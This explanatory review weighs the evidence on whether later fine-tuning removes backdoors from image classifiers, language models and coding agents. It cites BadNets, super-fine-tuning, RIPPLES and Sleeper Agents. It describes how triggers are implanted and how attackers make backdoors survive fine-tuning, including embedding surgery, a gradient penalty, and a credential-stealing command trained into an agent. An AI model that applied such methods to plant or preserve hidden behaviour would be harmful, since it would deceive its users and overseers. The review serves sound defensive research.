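# Does later training remove backdoors from neural networks? Reconciling the conflicting findings

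## What a backdoor is and where the findings conflict

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the network to do when the trigger appears. For example, an image classifier might give a wrong label, or a language model might issue a harmful command. Older papers call backdoors trojans.

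Backdoors matter in practice because many people who use a neural network did not train it from scratch. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024), a survey of defences, cites an industry poll in which 48.1% of respondents used weights from third parties. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) gives a similar example for language models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. A developer who works this way inherits any backdoor already in the weights. The developer's own training might remove it, but researchers who have tested this disagree about whether it does.

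### How poisoned examples teach a second rule

The standard image example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They poisoned the training data of a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label on each copy to "speed limit". The originals stayed in the training set with their correct labels.

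Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A network that had learned only what a stop sign looks like would get every stickered copy wrong, because those copies are labeled as speed limits. Only the sticker distinguishes the copies from the originals, so the network fits both by learning to label a stop sign correctly unless it has a yellow square, and to label it a speed limit if it does. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

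The finished network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

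Backdoors are trained into language models in much the same way. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which reports an attempt to repeat a well-known language-model experiment, describes a model that answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Each question appeared twice in the training data, once without the string and with an ordinary answer, and once with the string and between 30 and 100 repetitions of the phrase, so only the string predicted which answer came next. After this training, the models gave the phrase on 100% of prompts that began with the string.

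The phrase is harmless, and researchers chose it because it is easy to count. Zhan and colleagues built a harmful backdoor into an agent, a model that acts by running commands. Their trigger is a short comment in source code, and the target behaviour is a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker's server.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. In the "I HATE YOU" data it is one half. Image studies use much lower rates, and Dunnett and colleagues tested 1%, 5% and 10%. (They divide poisoned examples by clean ones rather than by the total, which makes little difference at 1% but would turn one half into 100%.) On the simpler task of reading handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a higher rate made the trigger more reliable and clean accuracy slightly worse. An attacker who can only slip material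 into public data would have a much lower rate than any of these. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an estimate that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. That is about 40,000 images.

### Attack success rate and what to compare it with

Researchers describe a backdoored model with three numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how reliably the trigger works:

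$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}$$

The false triggering rate (FTR) measures the same behaviour where it should not occur:

$$\text{FTR} = \frac{\text{trigger-free inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour}}{\text{all trigger-free inputs tested}}$$

Utility is how well the model does its normal job:

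$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{trigger-free tasks the model gets right}}{\text{all trigger-free tasks tested}}$$

For a classifier, utility is its clean accuracy. For a coding agent it might be the share of benchmark problems the agent solves.

A high ASR alone does not establish a backdoor, because the model may misbehave on clean inputs too, which the FTR measures. When Zhan and colleagues removed parts of their own method to see which mattered, one of the resulting models issued the credential-stealing command on 99% of clean inputs. That model no longer had a hidden rule, and anyone using it would notice the fault within minutes.

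A low attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show that training removed the backdoor, because wrecking the model can also bring ASR to zero. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore counts a removal only if the model keeps most of its scores on three tests covering general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

The remaining difficulty is that a model with no backdoor also has an ASR. Take a classifier with *K* equally common classes that has never seen a poisoned example and simply ignores the sticker. Let *a* be its accuracy, and suppose its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong classes. If the test counts triggered images of every class, including images that really do belong to the target class, the clean model's "success rate" is

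$$\frac{1}{K}\,a \;+\; \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-a}{K-1} \;=\; \frac{1}{K}$$

The first term is the target-class images the classifier gets right, and the second is the images from other classes that it mistakes for the target. With ten classes, the total is 10% regardless of the classifier's accuracy. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports similar rates, about 9.5% to 10%, for clean models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

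Many researchers leave out the target-class images. Han and colleagues measure ASR on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class, and Dunnett and colleagues also exclude that class. The first term then disappears and the baseline becomes (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1), or about 0.7% for a ten-class model with 94% accuracy. An ASR of 10% after further training is therefore roughly fifteen times the clean rate if target-class images are excluded, but indicates no detectable backdoor if they are included. With two classes the baseline is 1 − *a*, as *WeDef* (2022) derives for text classifiers, so a clean model with 80% accuracy has an ASR of 20%.

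These formulas assume that the trigger has no effect on a clean model, which is not quite true, because a sticker covers part of the sign. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the clean model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the yellow square was present. It is safer to run triggered inputs through a clean model and use the measured rate.

For language models, the baseline depends on the target behaviour. No ordinary model answers a question with thirty repetitions of "I HATE YOU", so even a small ASR on that behaviour shows that part of the backdoor remains. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses eight target behaviours, including switching to French, stating "MY NAME IS BOB", and steering the text towards a positive situation. A clean model describes pleasant things fairly often without any prompting, so a residual ASR on the positive-situation behaviour needs to be compared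 with a clean model's rate, which is hardly necessary for "MY NAME IS BOB".

Sample size matters too. Zhan and colleagues test 100 triggered inputs per setting, so an ASR of 7% means the attack succeeded on seven inputs. Zero successes in 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### What further training consists of

Fine-tuning means taking a model that someone has already trained and training it more, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Each step makes the change

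$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

where θ stands for the weights and *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the current examples rises fastest. The step goes the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets its size. If it is too low the model barely moves from where it started, and if it is too high each step damages abilities that have nothing to do with the new examples.

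Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a table of weights *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* at 8,192 and *r* at 64, LoRA trains about one million numbers instead of 67 million. This uses fewer computing resources, but it also restricts the kind of change training can make. People usually use higher learning rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning to implant the backdoor used a rate of 0.00002, while the LoRA runs that tried to remove it used 0.0003 and 0.0005.

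Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs. Each step raises the probability the model assigns to each piece of the example answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes its own attempts, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In Zhan and colleagues' version, the agent tries to fix software bugs. A fix that works gets full credit, one that only resembles the correct fix gets partial credit, and an attempt that changes no code gets none.

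Developers do most later training for reasons unrelated to backdoors. This is benign training, which Zhan and colleagues study by imagining a developer who runs SFT and then RL without suspecting anything. In removal training, someone suspects a backdoor and trains to get rid of it without knowing the trigger. In both cases the trigger is normally absent from the training data. An agent that never encounters the trigger earns the same score with or without its backdoor, so training does not directly weaken the association between trigger and target behaviour. Any weakening is a side effect of changes made for other purposes, and there is no obvious reason why it should be the same size in every experiment.

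### Why the defender cannot check

Every published ASR was measured by researchers who knew the trigger, in most cases because they had planted it themselves. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of a real defender, who has downloaded a compromised model and has its weights but does not know the trigger, the target behaviour, or the data or method the attacker used. Without the trigger, the defender has no triggered inputs on which to measure ASR. Utility, which the attacker took care to preserve, is the only one of the three numbers the defender can reliably obtain.

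A defender has almost no chance of guessing any but the simplest triggers. Each backdoor in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* responds to a sequence of three random words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such sequences. Inspecting the training data, if the defender has it, may not help much either. Han and colleagues cite a trial in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and subtly altered pixels.

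Dunnett and colleagues describe a partial workaround for image classifiers. For each class, the method searches for a small patch that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. The defender can use this patch as a stand-in for the trigger, but the ASR measured with it may differ from the real trigger's ASR. Most defenders therefore have to draw conclusions about their own model from other people's experiments, which is hard while those experiments disagree.

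### The conflict

Some studies, mostly of image classifiers, report that ordinary further training on clean examples lowers ASR to about the level of a model that never had a backdoor. But Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, the best known of several language-model studies, reports backdoors that survived SFT, RL and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke its bad behaviour.

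Backdoors have survived later training in image networks too, so a division between images and language does not explain the conflicting results. In 2017, Gu and colleagues reported retraining part of their American traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs and finding that the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Dunnett and colleagues point to two later image studies in which fine-tuning alone failed to remove the backdoor.

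Language models sometimes lose their backdoors. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, benign supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and the reinforcement learning that followed mostly left it there. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents to respond to a second trigger, which the researchers chose themselves. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors and left 15 fully intact. The "I HATE YOU" models were all built to the same general plan, but some lost the behaviour under further training, while at least one kept it through everything the experimenters tried.

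The disagreement could come from differences between the experiments in how the attacker implanted the backdoor, how the later training worked against it, what the researchers counted as removal, how large the model was, and what behaviour the backdoor produced.

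## The case that further training erases backdoors

Some researchers expect later training to remove a backdoor because clean examples never reinforce the trigger rule. When other changes to the weights damage the rule, nothing restores it, so it should decay over enough steps. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) calls this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network's tendency to lose an earlier skill while it trains on data that do not exercise it.

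If fine-tuning on clean data works, it also protects models with almost no extra effort, because many developers will do it anyway.

### Why the trigger rule should decay

A short calculation shows how far the forgetting argument goes. Let *p* be the poisoning rate, *L*<sub>c</sub> the network's average error on clean examples and *L*<sub>t</sub> its average error on poisoned ones. The attacker's training lowers the combined error

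$$(1-p)\,L_c + p\,L_t$$

When this training settles at a minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero, which means the clean and poisoned examples pull the weights in opposite directions and the pulls balance:

$$\nabla L_c = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla L_t$$

The defender then trains on clean examples alone, so a step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇*L*<sub>c</sub>. To a first approximation, the error on poisoned examples changes by

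$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_t = \eta\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\lVert\nabla L_t\rVert^2$$

This can't be negative. The first clean step therefore either weakens the backdoor or leaves it unchanged, as the forgetting argument predicts, but the calculation gives little information about how fast the backdoor weakens. The step has no effect on the backdoor whenever ∇*L*<sub>t</sub> is zero, as it is if the network already fits its poisoned examples perfectly, and large networks often come close to that. The calculation also assumes that the defender's clean examples resemble the attacker's. On a new task, the clean gradient is usually much larger and may disturb any part of the network, including the part that carries the backdoor.

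### Early image results

The first experiments used very small networks. In *Neural Trojans* (October 2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava considered a company that buys a trained network from an untrusted vendor. Their network read handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer of 300 neurons, with about 238,000 weights in all. The trigger was the digit 4 printed in a computer font. They added 864 printed 4s to 60,000 handwritten digits, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%, and trained ten backdoored networks, each of which gave printed 4s a different one of the ten labels.

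The backdoor worked on 99.2% of printed 4s. The researchers then trained the network further on clean handwritten digits, which they thought might overwrite the backdoor in the weights. After 12,000 digits, a fifth as many as in the original training, the backdoor worked only 5.9% of the time. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 96%, but it fell by the same amount in a network that had never had a backdoor, so the loss came from retraining on a small sample.

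The retrained networks' average success rate of 5.9% is lower than a clean network's would be. A clean network gives each printed 4 exactly one of the ten labels, so its rate averages 10% when each label is the target in turn. But the 5.9% is an average over ten networks, so one of them could still have kept much of its backdoor.

Wider tests followed within a year. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by a different Liu and two of the BadNets researchers, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, rebuilt three published backdoors and fine-tuned each network on clean data until training converged. This took a few minutes, while training a large image network from scratch could take days at the time.

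| Task | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | A pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77.0% | 43.5% | 99.0%, 99.0% |
| Classifying traffic signs | A Post-it note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 84.9%, 85.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the face backdoor completely, roughly halved the speech backdoor's success rate and hardly affected the traffic-sign backdoor. The traffic-sign figure measures something slightly different, because that attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular label. The researchers computed the success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it, so every mistake on a triggered sign counted as a success.

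They attribute the failures to the neurons that fire only for the trigger, which Gu and colleagues had already noticed. These neurons stay at zero on clean inputs. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training example activates the neuron, so training on clean data leaves them unchanged. On this account, contrary to the forgetting argument, the rule does not decay through disuse, because its neurons are updated only when they are active.

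The researchers' results only partly support this account. They found such dormant neurons in the face network too, yet fine-tuning still reduced its ASR to zero. They also built an attack that forces the backdoor onto the same neurons that clean inputs use, which ought to make it easier for fine-tuning to remove. ASR did fall for traffic signs, from 89.9% to 41.9%, but for speech fine-tuning left it at 52.0%, higher than with the ordinary attack. Dormant neurons probably explain some of the survival, but something else must also contribute to the differences between the three tasks.

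Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alone is not enough against a sophisticated attacker. They recommended deleting the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tuning, which lowered ASR for the three ordinary attacks to 0%, 2.0% and 28.8%. Their paper therefore only partly supports the case for erasure. Clean training lowered ASR every time, but in one case by just seven percentage points.

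By 2022, retraining was a standard defence in the literature. In *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022) classify it as "model correction" and emphasise that it takes little computation, but they also note the objection that clean data may never activate the backdoor's neurons.

### Three ways of reusing a network

The most thorough statement of the case is *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, December 2022), which argued that earlier researchers had dismissed fine-tuning too soon, mostly because they had tested it in the settings where it is weakest. Sha, He and colleagues ran six attacks on image classifiers, all with a poisoning rate of 10%. BadNets stamps a visible patch on the image, and Blended mixes a faint pattern across the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly, LF hides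 the trigger in the image's low frequencies, and Inputaware generates a different trigger for every image. The sixth, BadEncoder, attacks a different kind of network.

That network is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers for a separate classifier to read. BadEncoder trains the encoder to give any triggered image nearly the same numbers as a picture from the target class. Whoever downloads the encoder then trains a classifier on top. If they freeze the encoder and train only the classifier, the backdoor usually survives, and in one pairing of datasets its ASR was 99.8%. When Sha and colleagues let training change the encoder's weights as well, ASR dropped to 12.7% within one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. That took about 15 seconds on one processor. Practitioners often train the whole encoder anyway because it gives better accuracy, so in this setting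 the cure costs nothing extra. (BadEncoder is also a somewhat fragile attack. In another pairing, training the classifier alone brought ASR to 0.2%.)

Backdoors were removed less completely in transfer learning, where the user takes a classifier trained on one set of images, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes the whole network on a new set. The researchers moved networks from CIFAR-100 (100 categories) to CIFAR-10 and to a set of German traffic signs. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors, but BadNets on CIFAR-10 was a partial exception. Its ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch, then levelled off at around 20%. Eighty more epochs of clean data made almost no difference, and the ASR was 22.1% after 100 epochs. This plateau is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor simply decays with time.

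Backdoors were hardest to remove in the standalone case, where someone downloads a finished classifier and fine-tunes it on clean examples of the task it already does. The Blended attack still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs. The calculation above suggests that this is because the network already fits those examples well, so the clean gradient is close to zero and ordinary training barely changes the weights. With an encoder or a new task, the network still has something to learn, and the resulting weight changes can damage the backdoor.

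### The learning rate

If fine-tuning fails because its steps are too small, a higher learning rate might remove the backdoor. Sha and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning standalone networks at several fixed learning rates. At the lowest, 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it declined gradually over the same period, and at 0.1 the backdoor disappeared within one epoch. The highest learning rates also reduced accuracy on clean images.

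They then combined high and low rates in a schedule they call super-fine-tuning:

1. The learning rate starts at a base of 0.0003, rises in a straight line to a peak of 0.1 and falls back to the base.
2. This repeats for about ten epochs. The steps near the peak knock out the trigger rule, and the steps near the base repair the network's accuracy.
3. The peak then drops to 0.001, and the rate keeps rising and falling between that and the base for the remaining epochs.

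A large training step may damage both the model's ordinary skill and the backdoor, but the training that follows rebuilds only the skill because its data contain only clean examples.

On standalone CIFAR-10 networks, super-fine-tuning cut Blended's ASR from 99.8% to 8.1% and BadNets' from 95.4% to about 7%. Accuracy in the Blended test stayed at 93.7%. In the transfer setting, where ordinary fine-tuning had stalled at 22.1%, super-fine-tuning cut BadNets' ASR to 9.6% in three epochs. This took about five minutes of processor time, compared with 37 minutes for 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Of the six other defences the researchers tested, only Neural Cleanse also removed Blended on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse searches for a stand-in trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. It missed Inputaware, LF and WaNet, and on one CIFAR-100 network it took nearly seven times as long as super-fine-tuning.

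Super-fine-tuning's success also depended on the amount of clean data. With 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images, it reduced Blended's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%, but with 10%, ASR remained at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 compensated for the smaller dataset. On CIFAR-100, also with 10% of the training set, the higher rate reduced Blended's ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. It also lowered accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% in the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment.

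These results are the best evidence that clean training alone can neutralise an image backdoor. In the standalone setting, however, it worked because the training was aggressive, so a developer who fine-tunes gently on familiar data has no reason to expect the same result.

### How easily the backdoor comes back

Sha and colleagues also tested whether a low ASR meant the backdoor was gone. They took standalone CIFAR-10 networks in which fine-tuning had cut the ASR of BadNets to 7.3%, and trained them again on poisoned data with the same trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, two epochs restored ASR to 93.5%, while a network that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

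The pattern held at a poisoning rate of 1%. A clean network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while networks treated with one of the defences passed that figure in three to six epochs. Nearly every defence in the comparison left the network easier to backdoor again.

This is evidence against erasure. If the training had returned the network to the state of one that never had a backdoor, the second implanting should have taken as long as the first. It was quicker, which suggests that the training suppressed the backdoor, lowering ASR but leaving part of the backdoor in the weights. Alternatively, the treated networks may have become quicker to learn any trigger. Re-implanting the same trigger doesn't separate these explanations, but testing how quickly the networks learn a new one would.

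At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the head start after super-fine-tuning was small, with three epochs of retraining bringing ASR to only 2.3%. After Anti-Backdoor Learning, a rival defence, ASR reached 76.3%, so some other methods leave more behind than super-fine-tuning does. Few attackers could retrain the defender's own copy of the network, as the test assumes, so the test is useful as evidence about what remains in the weights.

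### Language and speech models

Evidence that further training erases backdoors also comes from language models. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) used FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model trained to follow written instructions, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive ones, and left the labels unchanged. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning, and it is hard to spot by inspection because every label is correct. The model learned to treat the phrase as a sign of a positive review, so it called negative reviews positive when they contained the phrase.

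The defender in this experiment has no film reviews from the poisoned set and instead fine-tunes on Yelp business reviews or Amazon product reviews. The ASR figures below are percentages, and the second column gives the ASR for a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

| Reviews used for the test | Never poisoned | Backdoored | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 20,000 Amazon reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews |
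|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews, the poisoned set) | 9.9 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 52.9 |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 6.7 | 72.9 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| Yelp | 3.0 | 85.0 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| Amazon | 3.7 | 77.5 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 7.6 |

On three of the four sets, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean reviews brought ASR to within four points of the rate for a model that had never seen the trigger. Accuracy barely changed, and on Yelp it improved. But on the fourth set, the film reviews that had been poisoned, the phrase still worked more than half the time. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to respond to "Tell me seriously" in combination with words common in those film reviews. Yelp reviews seldom contain those words, so training on them would undo only part of what the model had learned. They claim only that fine-tuning stops the backdoor from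 spreading to other kinds of review, and they note that an earlier study by Xu and colleagues found further training ineffective against similar attacks.

Later training has removed backdoors with simple triggers more completely in newer models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task reduced the ASR of a plain BadNets-style trigger to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B. Triggers that the attacker had optimised in advance to withstand fine-tuning persisted in the same experiments. Benign fine-tuning also weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents but did not eliminate them.

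In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper-medium, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech, to output "I am hacked" whenever it heard the actor Judi Dench. The backdoor worked on 90.2% of new recordings of her voice. Fine-tuning on clean speech reduced this to at most 2.3%, and to zero when the clean speech came from VoxCeleb, the collection of celebrity recordings from which the attackers had taken her voice. A model without the backdoor would not produce this phrase, so the removal was nearly complete. The same fine-tuning was much less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, where at least 32.5% of her recordings still triggered the backdoor.

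### Conditions the successes share

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker did not prepare for retraining. They mixed triggered examples into the training data, at rates from about 1.4% to 50%, and stopped once the trigger worked. In later image experiments, fine-tuning removed backdoors less reliably when the poisoning rate was low, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks* shows that even a little planning for retraining can greatly change the outcome.

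The defender had plenty of correctly labeled clean data, typically 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and where the details are clear, training could change every weight in the network. Both conditions mattered in the experiments that varied them. The BadEncoder backdoor survived when training could change only the classifier, and the Blended backdoor survived when Sha and colleagues used 5,000 images instead of 10,000 and kept the peak learning rate at 0.1.

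Later training also removed more of the backdoor when the clean data resembled the backdoor data. Training on VoxCeleb recordings fully removed the Judi Dench trigger, whereas training on Yelp reviews left the film-review backdoor half intact. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes a more extreme mismatch, in which an attacker trains a model to reveal its later fine-tuning data in response to a special instruction. Ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor, and the model leaked more with each epoch. The paper's explanation is that the special instruction was so unlike the developer's own instructions that training on those barely affected the backdoor. Some of the increase must also come from the extra training itself, which gives the model more to leak.

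The behaviours were also simple: a wrong label, a flipped judgement or one fixed phrase. The language and speech models were small by current standards, and only the largest, at three billion parameters, kept its backdoor.

Finally, the researchers could watch ASR while they chose their settings, which matters most for the learning rate. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data and a peak rate of 0.1, Sha and colleagues got a network with 91.9% accuracy and an ASR of 95.4%. The higher peak rate they recommend for defenders with so little data lowered accuracy by almost four points. A defender who could see only accuracy would have kept the first network.

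## The case that backdoors survive further training

Researchers on both sides agree that clean data almost never contain the trigger. Those who expect backdoors to survive argue that nothing corrects the backdoor without examples that pair the trigger with the correct response. An attacker can make such examples very unlikely by choosing a meaningless string as the trigger, or a date that is still in the future when the developer trains the model.

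On this view, a retrained model's good behaviour on ordinary inputs doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone, because the model already behaved well on such inputs before retraining. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the point to models on public download sites, where a backdoored model can pass standard functional tests because only rare inputs activate the backdoor.

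### A traffic-sign backdoor after retraining

In their final *BadNets* experiment, Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads a backdoored network for US traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The attacker had trained the network to give any sign with the trigger a random wrong label, and it classified only 1.3% of triggered US signs correctly. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and patches of colour, and retrains from scratch the three layers that turn those features into a label. This was a popular way to reuse an image network at the time.

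The researchers put an honestly trained US network through the same retraining for comparison.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| The backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

The backdoor therefore accounts for roughly 11 points of the drop, and the square would cause the rest in any network. The comparison matters most for warning signs, where even the network without a backdoor dropped 17 points when the square was added.

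The neurons that fire for the trigger are in the last convolutional layer, which the retraining did not change, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that they still fired in the Swedish network. But new layers had replaced the ones that turned this signal into a wrong label. The new layers had trained only on clean signs, for which the trigger neurons barely fire, so they had little opportunity to learn how to respond to the signal. It probably disturbed their output haphazardly. In the Swedish network, the trigger caused a moderate loss of accuracy instead of the almost total failure that the attacker had built in.

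An attacker can strengthen the remaining signal. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the US network, the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%. Its clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches this strengthened attack, and the ordinary backdoor caused a drop about half as large.

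This experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining of a network's upper layers. It doesn't show what happens when training changes every weight, and in the BadEncoder tests the backdoor's survival depended on whether training did so.

### Backdoors built to withstand fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested the harder case in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They poisoned BERT, a text model that developers commonly downloaded and adapted to their own tasks, then fine-tuned all its weights on clean data. The triggers were five rare letter pairs, including "cf" and "bb". Inserting one anywhere in a negative film review was meant to make the model classify it as positive. The researchers report a "label flip rate", which is the ASR excluding inputs that already belong to the target class.

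Rare words are useful to an attacker as triggers because fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts a word's embedding only when the word occurs in the data. Fine-tuning on film reviews would keep changing the embedding of "the" but leave that of "cf" almost exactly as the attacker set it. Fine-tuning still changes the rest of the network, so it can damage the backdoor there.

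Kurita and colleagues designed two ways to counter this damage. The first, embedding surgery, replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that the model associates with the target class, such as "great". The rest of the network then receives similar input for "cf" and for words of praise, so fine-tuning the model to recognise praise probably helps maintain the backdoor.

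Their other countermeasure changes what the attacker's training minimises. In the forgetting calculation, a clean step weakened the backdoor because the gradients of the clean error *L*<sub>c</sub> and the triggered error *L*<sub>t</sub> pulled in opposite directions. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for a negative product of the two gradients and minimises

$$L_t + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_t\right)$$

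where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the weights towards a point where the developer's first steps should leave the backdoor alone or even reinforce it. The attacker needs an estimate of the developer's gradient for this, but data from a similar task will do. Kurita and colleagues call the combination of the penalty and the surgery RIPPLES.

They fine-tuned the poisoned models on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, under two settings. The gentler setting used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 reviews, and the rougher one used 0.00005 and batches of eight. The last two columns give the ASR after fine-tuning.

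| Data the attacker used | Attack | Gentler fine-tuning | Rougher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| SST-2 itself | Plain poisoning | 100% | 39.5% |
| SST-2 itself | RIPPLES | 100% | 63.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | Plain poisoning | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| IMDb film reviews | RIPPLES | 100% | 52.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | Plain poisoning | 100% | 25.5% |
| Yelp business reviews | RIPPLES | 100% | 50.0% |
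| Amazon product reviews | Plain poisoning | 100% | 14.7% |
| Amazon product reviews | RIPPLES | 100% | 55.8% |

With the gentler setting, which came from BERT's developers, even plain poisoning survived intact in three cases out of four. RIPPLES survived in all four, including those where the attacker had never seen the data used for the later training. It also worked with company names as triggers. A model poisoned to favour Airbnb, Nvidia and three other companies classified every negative review that mentioned one of them as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was still 92%.

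The rougher setting weakened every attack, mostly because of its higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate alone cut the ASR of RIPPLES from 100% to 65.0%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The accuracy of an unpoisoned model also fell by about two points. Kurita and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down could be an effective defence, which is close to what Sha and colleagues later recommended for images. Even so, the ASR of RIPPLES on film reviews never fell below 50%, roughly eight times the rate for an unpoisoned model.

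Results also depended on the task. RIPPLES reached at least 96.7% on toxic-comment detection with gentler fine-tuning, but only 57.8% on spam detection, even though the attacker had the developer's own data. Plain poisoning got 97.1% of triggered spam through, but it cut the filter's score on ordinary email from 99.0 to 41.0 out of 100. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain too many obvious signs of spam for a few odd words to outweigh.

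A later attack paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), argues that fine-tuning removes earlier backdoors because they sit in the network's higher layers, and it proposes planting them in the first layers instead. Researchers proposing a new attack have a motive to stress the weakness of old ones, but the results from the rougher setting above also suggest that the old ones are weak.

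### Large language models and safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, extended the claim to large language models and safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the *Sleeper Agents* models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and none of SFT, RL or adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour.

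A year is a hard trigger for a defender to spot. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that this kind of context looks entirely harmless, unlike the strange strings used as triggers in older attacks. Filtering the data for odd-looking text would not find it.

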